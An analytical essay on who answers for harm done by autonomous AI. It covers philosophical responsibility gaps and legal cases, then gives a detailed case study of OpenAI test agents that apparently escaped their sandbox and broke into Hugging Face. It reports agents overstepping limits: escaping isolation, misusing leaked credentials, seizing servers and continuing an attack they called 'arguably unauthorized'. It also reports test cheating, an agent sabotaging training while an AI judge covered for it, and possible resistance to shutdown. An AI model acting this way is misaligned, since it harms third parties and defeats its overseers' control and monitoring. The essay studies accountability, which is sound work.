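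The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. If an employee loses her job after making a report, her employer has to prove that it dismissed her for another reason. The AI Office also has a confidential online tool for people who work with AI developers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). But the directive mainly protects reports made inside the company or to the authorities, so it might not cover conversations with an outside evaluator like the one at issue in OpenAI's dismissals. It also may not help employees in San Francisco much.

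Companies get a vaguer promise of leniency for reporting their own breaches. Under the Act, national authorities must consider self-reporting when they set a fine, but there is no fixed discount. A developer's lawyers therefore can't tell it how much reporting a breach would reduce the fine, and they may advise it to wait.

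## Whether autonomous systems leave harm that nobody answers for

A fine or a prison sentence makes sense only if somebody did something wrong. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent thoroughly and a company uses it as instructed, but the agent still destroys a stranger's records in a way that nobody predicted. Some philosophers think nobody is responsible in such a case, and call this a responsibility gap. If these gaps are common, people can't base their trust in AI agents on the expectation that someone will answer for the harm the agents cause.

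### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes an office lift that learns by trial and error where to wait. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child.

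Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, considers a worse case, in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He doubts that anyone could fairly stand trial for it. Together, the two papers make roughly this argument:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have known the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns or makes its own choices can act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could control or foresee.
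3. The machine itself can't take the blame, because nothing anyone does to it would count as punishment.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up machines that learn, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody can be held responsible for some of the harm they cause. Sparrow thinks that someone must be responsible for every death in a just war, so he concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong.

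To defend the claim about punishment, Sparrow imagines an army docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it. He argues that none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes the idea of punishing robots more seriously, because a robot that used information to pursue its goals would be making choices and acting intentionally. But a machine could make choices without feeling anything. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI system suffers, so a court could not know whether it had punished one.

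### Choosing to use the system

People who choose to release or use an autonomous system can be responsible for that choice without foreseeing the particular accident. Suppose tests show that an AI agent deletes the wrong files in one out of every 100,000 tasks. A company that gives it a million tasks a month should expect about ten such accidents, even though it can't predict which customers will lose their files. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

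Sparrow thinks that if "autonomous" only means unpredictable, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for the people it kills. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible in the same way for people killed by stray shells, because she knows that some will miss. But Sparrow thinks a weapon that chooses its own targets is more like a grown-up child, whose actions the parents no longer answer for.

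A weapon's autonomy does not seem to clear the commander of responsibility for sending it to a place where it might kill the wrong people, because people can be responsible for what others freely choose to do. Someone who hires a killer is guilty of murder even though the killer could have refused. A father who gives his angry teenage son a loaded gun shares the blame if the son shoots someone.

IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that the responsibility gap is only as credible as the machine's autonomy. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, explain that engineers call a system autonomous if it works without a prompt at each step, while philosophers who follow Kant reserve the word for a being that governs itself by principles it has thought about and endorsed. They say that no current AI system can do this, and that confusing the two meanings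 hides human decisions. For example, if an agent deletes a database, somebody gave it permission to delete things.

Reasonable testing would still miss some kinds of harm. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller regard this as nothing new, because bridges sometimes collapse even though the builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that people broadly agree on what reasonable care means for a bridge, but not for AI. Their objection is fair, but it is a reason to write standards for AI rather than evidence that nobody can be responsible.

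### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a senior officer or politician sign a "blank check", agreeing in advance to take responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In return, that person would get the prestige of a high office. Under their proposal, someone can be responsible for what a weapon did without having had control over it. They think the arrangement is fair because the person consents to it, and that blaming an unwilling person would be scapegoating.

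Consent can create a duty to pay or resign, but it can't make someone guilty. A man who agrees to serve his brother's prison sentence is still innocent of the crime. In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener proposes only that people can take on a duty to answer for what an AI system does. He does not think this makes them liable to blame or punishment.

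In a later paper, *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that many people already have this duty, whether or not they agreed to it. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong.

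Suppose a self-driving car's software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. The car then skids and crashes because its owner has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. On Kiener's view, both the engineer and the owner owe the victim an answer, so AI creates an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap.

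This convincingly describes how a decent engineer should behave, but it gives victims little. The lorry driver can do his duty by saying that he took care and was unlucky. If forty people each owe a family an explanation, each may expect someone else to give it. A company could avoid this by naming one executive in advance who will answer for an agent, as British banks must do for their main activities. If that executive could refuse to release the agent and would lose her bonus after a serious accident, her approval would also be some evidence that she thinks it is safe.

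### Paying without blame

The law has long made people pay for harm they did not choose and could not have prevented. An employer is liable when its delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, however well it trained him. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it escapes and mauls a neighbour, whatever precautions she took. Compensation under these rules does not have to depend on blame, so the rules are compatible with every step of the philosophers' argument about blame. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), accepts that similar rules could compensate people harmed by robots.

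The comparison with employees is imperfect because the cyclist normally has to show that the driver was careless. A court can't decide whether an AI agent was careless until it decides what a careful agent would have done. The rules for animals avoid that question by making some owners liable without fault. Many legal systems are stricter about tigers than about dogs, and a dog's owner may be liable in this way only if they knew the dog was dangerous. A legislature could draw the same distinction between agents, based on what their developers learned in testing.

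### The wish to punish somebody

Danaher is more worried about what compensation leaves out. When people suffer harm, they look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. Experiments suggest that they choose punishments mostly by how blameworthy the offender was, even if they say they care about deterrence. As robots do more, they will cause more harm. But robots probably can't deserve punishment, and neither do programmers who neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk of it. Even if a large team deserves some blame, each member's share may seem trivial beside a death. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, where people want to punish someone but nobody is a proper target.

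He considers treating the managers of robot companies like military commanders, who can be guilty of crimes that their troops commit. This could be fairer if managers knew the rule before they entered the business, but it can also lead to serious injustice. In 1946 the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines, although he had allegedly lost contact with them. Later versions of the rule are more lenient, so there may again be nobody to answer for the harm when a commander could not have known about it. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke is more optimistic that the chain of command can solve the problem for weapons, but most companies' chains of command are less clear than an army's.

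Danaher admits that someone who believes strictly in deserved punishment may see no gap here, because nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. If a careful company's agent does something unforeseeable, victims will understandably be angry, but perhaps nobody ought to go to prison. The gap should also be rarer than his argument suggests, because a manager who releases an agent despite alarming test results is reckless, and victims can reasonably want her punished.

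People who want someone punished may settle for the wrong person or retaliate themselves. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. In a city near Phoenix, people threw rocks at another company's self-driving vans and slashed their tyres.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, only one of which concerns blame. They point out that these gaps can arise even with systems that do not learn.

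| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain a decision to the people it affects | A doctor who can't tell a patient how an AI system reached its diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | Contractors who can't or won't say why their benefits software made mistakes |
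| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and can do it | A manager who sincerely thinks her product's effect on privacy is not her concern |

Closing one of these gaps may not close the others. A no-fault fund could pay the crash victim, but it would not help the doctor explain her diagnosis. It might even make the manager less careful, since the fund would pay for her mistakes.

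### The human who takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Newspapers blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, and the readings the operators used instead were wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to clear when the accident began. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but she argues that the focus on them drew attention away from the people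 who had designed the control room and neglected maintenance.

Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) calls Air France Flight 447 the clearest example. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died.

The Uber test car had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was supposed to take over in an emergency. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but had not identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking during self-driving tests and reduced the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023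 and got three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame, but Uber's managers had relied on one bored person to notice every danger.

Companies that use AI agents often promise that a human will approve important actions. Medsker and Virmani warn that this can protect the company more than the public. A reviewer needs to know why the agent proposed an action and whether anyone could undo it, and she needs enough time to think and the power to stop it. If she must review 300 actions an hour, she has 12 seconds for each. She will probably approve almost everything, and the company can blame her when one goes wrong.

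Medsker and Virmani give the example of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025 it was supposed to fix a fault but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That was a human mistake, but so was leaving Kiro out of the rule that required two people to approve such changes when an engineer made them.

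### A careful company and an agent with nothing to lose

Even if the law holds the right company liable, DeBardeleben's accountability asymmetry remains, because the agent itself has nothing to lose. He thinks this matters because many failures begin with a shortcut that looks reasonable at the time. He imagines an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation and could make it finish by switching off a check that had been warning of a real error. A scientist tempted to do the same would have to consider the risk to her career.

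Arguably, none of this matters if the company is careful. Suppose a scientist takes such shortcuts 2% of the time and an agent takes them 10% of the time. If the laboratory adds a reviewer that catches 80% of the agent's shortcuts, they get through only 2% of the time. The agent is then as safe as the scientist, although it still has nothing to lose. DeBardeleben similarly recommends that the process that proposes an action should not be the only one that approves or audits it.

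The reviewer has to be independent, however. Suppose it shares the agent's blind spots, so it misses half of the shortcuts and catches 80% of the rest. Then 6% get through, three times as many as with the scientist. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments at Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and an AI judge declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. Even a careful company won't notice such a problem unless it tests its reviewers by planting bad actions for them to find.

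A company can reduce how much harm reaches the people at risk, which is what matters to them, without giving its agents anything to lose. But this depends on the company being careful. In a careless company, an employee may still refuse to falsify a result because she could lose her licence. Replacing her with an agent that has no such fear removes that protection. As agents take over more work, the pressure on companies therefore has to increase to make up for the pressure that employees used to feel personally.

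### How the law finds someone to answer

Judges and legislators have mostly refused to let companies blame their machines. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about cheaper fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket, and the airline refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to argue that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 because a company is responsible for all the information on its website, and it awarded Moffatt C$812. Medsker and Virmani point out that his case was unusually simple, with one victim, one company and an obvious cause.

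California's AB 316 turns a similar principle into law by barring defendants from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. But it doesn't make them automatically liable. The injured person still has to prove her claim, and the defendant can still argue that somebody else was at fault or, as in Matthias's argument, that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat then can't be prosecuted if the car runs a red light while driving itself, but she still has to insure it and take over if it gives her enough warning. Regulators can fine the company or suspend its authorisation, and managers can go to prison if they hide safety information. A 2018 law makes the car's insurer pay victims first, then lets it recover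 the money from whoever was at fault. The government aims to bring the whole 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027.

The Act should prevent most moral crumple zones, but its rule that drivers must take over when warned could create new ones. A driver who has been reading for an hour may not understand the situation in ten seconds, so much will depend on how much warning regulators require the car to give.

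American juries often have to divide the blame. In 2019 George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Florida when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car drove through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator. The claimants in Benavides v. Tesla argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

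In August 2025 the jury held the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The verdict shows that a company can't count on a jury to put all the blame on a driver just because it tells drivers to stay alert.

A car with no driver raises a simpler problem. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo robotaxi after an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket. The legal gap was small, and legislators had already passed a law to close it. Since July 2026, police have been able to send a notice to the company.

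California can also restrict a company's permit. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt at the construction site and that there were no collisions. It also paused freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

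The department only had to decide that the cars were dangerous and that Waymo held the permit. It didn't have to wait for an injury or prove that any engineer had been careless. This avoids the philosophical argument, but it works because robotaxis are easy to find and, unlike most AI agents, need permits.

### Making an AI system a legal person

A company is a legal person, so it can own money, sign contracts and defend lawsuits. Legislators could give an AI system the same status and make it pay for the harm it does. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" for this purpose. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and in 2020 Parliament said that AI systems have no legal personality. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI systems legal personhood.

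An AI system would need money before it could compensate anyone. In ancient Rome, a slave could run a business with a fund called a *peculium*, and his creditors could usually claim from his master only up to the value of the fund. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital version for robots. This would help victims only if the fund were large enough and the owner could not empty it.

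Suppose a trading agent has a fund of $100,000. One of its strategies would earn its owner $20,000 but has a 1% chance of causing strangers a $10 million loss. If the owner is liable for the full loss, his expected cost is $100,000, so he stops the agent from using the strategy. If only the fund is liable, his expected cost is $1,000, so he lets the agent go ahead. If the loss then occurred, the victims would recover one cent for each dollar they lost.

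This is why critics call legal personhood a liability shield. Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made that objection in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), and Bryson had the same fear in warning about the "ultimate shell company". Legislators could remove the shield by making the agent liable in addition to the people behind it. But then victims could get most of the benefit of the agent's legal status from compulsory insurance instead.

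Sanctions are even harder to design. Champagne and Tonkens point out that fines on companies work because they hurt human beings. A fine would change an AI agent's behaviour only if the agent wanted the money for something. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems with the right to own property and make contracts would have more to lose from conflict with humans. Granting those rights might work for a system with lasting goals, but DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own future might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. If a system ran as a thousand copies, a court would also have to decide which of them to punish.

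### Agents with no owner

Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, points out that California knew whom to sue over the Hugging Face break-in because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, imagines an agent called Lucy that starts on a teenager's laptop or in a laboratory, copies itself to a rented server and pays the bills from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody else controls. Lopez says that nobody has documented such a system, but that no technical obstacle prevents one.

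Even in Lucy's case, whoever launched the agent with internet access, a wallet and no reliable way to stop it is responsible for doing so, but finding that person is difficult. In November 2026, the Linux Foundation launched the Agent Name Service, a project meant to help people check who is behind an agent, as domain names and security certificates do for websites. An escaped agent would have no reason to register, so the service would help most if banks and server companies refused to deal with unregistered agents.

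A cryptocurrency case gives some idea of what courts might do. In 2021 the founders of a trading platform handed control of it to Ooki DAO, an online organisation run by the votes of its token holders. American regulators said the founders hoped to put the platform beyond the reach of the law. The regulators fined the founders $250,000 and sued the organisation. Nobody appeared in court to defend it. In 2023 a federal judge held that it was a "person" under the relevant law, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to close.

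The judge treated Ooki DAO as a person to hold it liable, whereas critics of AI personhood fear that companies would use the status to escape liability. A similar rule could help victims of an agent like Lucy by giving them something to sue and a claim to whatever is in its wallet. American maritime law already lets people sue a ship and have it seized in port, even if its owner is out of reach. Unlike a ship, however, an agent might have little of value and could copy itself. A court may be unable to open Lucy's wallet, although it could order an exchange to freeze the money or a server company to shut down a copy. Victims might still need an industry fund like the one for people hit by untraced drivers.

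Such a rule would also have to keep whoever launched the agent liable if they were later identified. Otherwise, developers of dangerous agents would have a good reason to make sure nobody could trace the agents to them.

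## A test case: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. Nearly five months later, it is still unclear what OpenAI owes and to whom, even though this should be an easy case for holding someone to account. OpenAI is known to have owned the agents, admits what they did, and can afford to pay.

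### What the agents did

The fullest account comes from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report. OpenAI was using 898 hacking exercises to measure how well its models could attack software. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see everything the models could do. The agents were supposed to work alone, without access to the internet.

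The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on these began leaving messages for one another in a shared software service. On 8 July they got out of the test environment and onto the internet, where they looked for answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have some.

One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials on a public page. From 11 to 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's other services, including internal messaging. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

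The break-in didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already cheated to get the right answer, but they had read online that the test would also check how they found it, which OpenAI's version didn't do.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know whose agents were responsible.

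The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI staff began investigating after an alert about suspicious activity inside the company's own systems. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, which had already cancelled some of them. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

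The agents had been on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI noticed. They had also taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored files in someone's account on a service that OpenAI has not named. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### Who could have foreseen what

People made several decisions that let the agents attack Hugging Face, although no one at OpenAI told the agents to do so. OpenAI's technical report describes most of these decisions.

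| When | What people at OpenAI did | What they could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tests | Switched off safeguards and did not run the monitors that read models' reasoning | A model taking a hacking test might hack something else |
| During training | Trained the research model to be very persistent and to work with other agents | A persistent model might cheat when it can't solve a task |
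| Late May | One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what was going on | The test environment no longer isolated the agents |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced suspicious activity to agents in a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop | The agents might go on to attack something else |
| 5–7 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of the shared service, repaired it and restarted the tests | Agents that had taken control once might do it again |

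OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that stop a model from hacking, since the test measures how well it can hack. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor can read an agent's reasoning without affecting its score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

The decision of 27 June is the hardest to defend. If stopping the test would have cost $5 million in delays and a break-in at another company would have done $100 million of harm, then stopping was worthwhile at any chance of a break-in above 5%. The on-call staff knew that the agents were already using an improvised message board to move around OpenAI's network. That was enough to see the danger, even though the staff could not have known which company the agents would attack.

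There were earlier signs that OpenAI's agents might target Hugging Face. On 13 May an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's leaked credentials to look for a file, and on 26 May other agents used six more. OpenAI has found no evidence that the activity of 26 May led to the July break-in, but someone reading the logs could have learned that its agents were misusing Hugging Face accounts. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, says that OpenAI had also co-authored a paper predicting this kind of behaviour.

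This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. Different people had seen the messages, the internet access and the compromised service, but apparently nobody connected them in time. A leader who never heard about the messages has a partial excuse, but OpenAI's excuse is much weaker because it decides which warnings reach its leaders and who can stop a test. OpenAI has since said that staff should pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

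### Replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee"

At a Senate hearing in late September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested taking the long reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

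The comparison with an employee fits what the agents did and, surprisingly, also what they wrote while doing it. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on. An employee who wrote that would find it hard to claim they had made an honest mistake.

The comparison is weaker on the question of OpenAI's guilt. American courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit, even if no manager knew. In effect, they attribute the employee's guilty state of mind to the company. Ohm's substitution therefore introduces a person who knew what was happening, which prosecutors lack in the actual case. The law has no settled way of attributing the "knowledge" of software to its owner.

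An employee might also have stopped for fear of losing her career or her freedom, which is the accountability asymmetry that DeBardeleben describes.

The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* compares the attacker to a bear. If "escaped bear" replaced "AI agent" in the reports, they would read like a zoo's account of how its keepers found a hole in the fence, patched it and put the bear back, and nobody would ask what the bear intended. This comparison understates how well the agents planned and cooperated, but the question it raises about OpenAI is more useful than the question of intent, because it concerns what the company knew about how securely the agents were contained.

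### Why a hacking charge is unlikely

The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. According to Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff did not know that their agents were inside Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit in the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

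In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He said he had never meant to do any damage. An appeal court upheld his conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1991 because he had intended the program to get into other people's computers, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he also intended the damage. OpenAI has the defence that Morris lacked, because it did not intend its agents to leave the test environment.

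The Act punishes reckless damage only if the person broke in intentionally. It has no offence of recklessly letting a program break into a stranger's computer, which arguably best describes what OpenAI did if its staff understood the danger when they let the tests continue.

Prosecutors can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. They have to show that the defendant thought something was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out. Failing to run a monitor would not normally be enough.

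### Why repeated incidents weaken a defence of surprise

The Hugging Face break-in was one of several. Agents at OpenAI had also attacked RubyGems, a software distribution service for programmers, in May. In June they got into Australian government websites without permission, including a Medicare data portal, but did not reach anyone's medical records. Ghoshal (2026), in *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?*, calls this arguably the first breach of a government network by an AI system. OpenAI disclosed a hack of another Australian agency on 2 October, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). Johnson reports that models at Anthropic, Meta and Google have also carried out unauthorised hacks.

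The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the company responsible for the first incident could claim that it didn't know its agents were capable of this. Suppose a company runs 200 hacking tests a year and thinks each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a break-in. It should expect one break-in every 50 years. If three happen in the first year, its estimate was almost certainly far too low. Unless it changes something, it should expect about three more the next year and could hardly claim to be surprised by them.

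This argument has limits. A company that rebuilds its test environment after an accident may still be surprised by a new kind of failure. The hacking law also seems to require knowledge of a particular break-in, not just knowledge that some agent will probably break in somewhere. Repeated incidents are more useful in a negligence claim, where it is generally enough that a reasonable company would have foreseen this kind of harm.

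The attacks on RubyGems and the Australian websites happened before the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI did not discover the Australian attacks until August, so those are not evidence that its staff knew about the danger in July. The warnings of late May and 27 June are much better evidence of that.

A rule based on knowledge therefore gives companies a reason not to monitor their agents closely, because each incident a company discovers weakens its defence to the next one. Legislators could avoid this by making it an offence for companies to fail to monitor their agents.

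### Consumer protection and the states

Regulators could instead treat the hacks as an unfair business practice. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But to call a practice unfair, the FTC has to show that the practice causes consumers substantial injury, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The main victim was a company, and it isn't clear that its users lost much. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

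State laws can go further. Florida's Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, before the break-in. The complaint is mainly about ChatGPT's effects on the public and seeks to hold Altman personally liable. On 28 September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Such an order would restrict the company far more than most fines, but Florida would have to persuade a judge that a consumer protection case about a chatbot justifies controlling research in California.

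Other states are still gathering evidence. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to keep all its records of the break-in (Stan 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*), and Alabama opened an investigation of OpenAI and Altman. California announced a subpoena on 1 October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Delaware has served one too, a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company (Baker 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Subpoenas can reveal who knew what on 27 June, which OpenAI's own reports do not fully explain, though receiving one doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

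### The lawsuit

On 29 September a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, accusing it of breaking California's computer crime law. This is apparently the first public case that tries to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to CNBC reporting cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. It isn't asking for damages.

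OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". There were no reports of a ruling by early December.

LASST faces at least three obstacles. The first is that it has to show that it was itself injured, since the agents broke into Hugging Face and not LASST. It says that its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident. This argument has some support, because California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law if it had to divert resources to deal with an unfair practice that threatened its mission. The court may still ask whether LASST had to give those briefings or chose to.

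Another obstacle is that California's computer crime law, like the federal one, punishes people who act knowingly. LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it still has to prove that OpenAI itself had the required knowledge. LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's account of May and June gives this some support, although it suggests that nobody realised the agents had reached Hugging Face. AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so OpenAI could argue that the statute doesn't cover an injury that LASST suffered only by responding to the news.

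Even a victory might achieve less than LASST hopes. The injunction would forbid only what OpenAI does "knowingly". If OpenAI didn't notice for 11 days that its agents had broken into another company, the court would face the same argument again. An order to monitor every hacking test, or to stop a test after a serious alert, would be easier to enforce.

### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face could have made a much simpler claim, because it was the victim and can show its losses. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, thinks a company that runs an AI security tool is fully liable if something goes wrong. In a negligence claim, Hugging Face could use OpenAI's own reports as evidence and would not have to prove that anyone knew about the break-in. It might still have trouble recovering purely financial losses. If a court accepted Porcaro's argument that such agents are abnormally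 dangerous, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness.

But Hugging Face chose not to sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of the incident and $100 million of computing power to build defences against similar attacks. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argues that what OpenAI owes depends on the cause. On this view, if the agents escaped on their own, the whole field needs new defences and OpenAI should help pay for them, but if an engineer made a mistake, OpenAI owes only an apology.

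That seems to get liability backwards, because a company normally owes more when its employees were careless. The two explanations are also compatible, since the agents found their own way out and people at OpenAI missed several chances to stop them.

Delangue's request could produce the records sooner than a lawsuit, and better defences would help companies other than Hugging Face. But OpenAI can say no, and the request does nothing for the Modal customer or anyone else whose account the agents used. Hugging Face may also want to avoid a fight with OpenAI, which is one of its customers. LASST's founder told WIRED that there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. It is unclear whether OpenAI has provided any of the computing power.

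### What politicians and OpenAI have proposed

In October the White House ordered AI companies to disclose such incidents and help repair the damage. Without disclosure, the owner of a hacked system may never learn whose agents were responsible. But a company can disclose only what it has found, and OpenAI took about two months to find the Australian break-ins. The White House also can't give victims a new right to sue, because that would require legislation.

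Senators have proposed civil and criminal liability for AI companies. Their most important choice will be what a prosecutor or victim has to prove. A new crime that required knowledge would probably not cover a case like this one, but a crime that required only a break-in could send careful people to prison. Recklessness seems a reasonable standard for criminal cases, because it would cover managers who knew about a serious risk and ignored it. Victims should have to prove less than that to get compensation.

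Bailey doubts that rewriting the hacking law would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. But a law against recklessly letting a program break into other people's computers wouldn't have to mention AI. It would also cover a researcher who recklessly released a computer virus.

Altman's suggestion of a liability framework for models that can carry out cyberattacks has added to a dispute about whether AI laboratories want to accept liability or escape it. OpenAI would be accepting more liability if the framework added a federal duty to pay victims and left state law alone, but the framework could amount to an exemption if it capped payments and blocked lawsuits under state laws such as AB 316.

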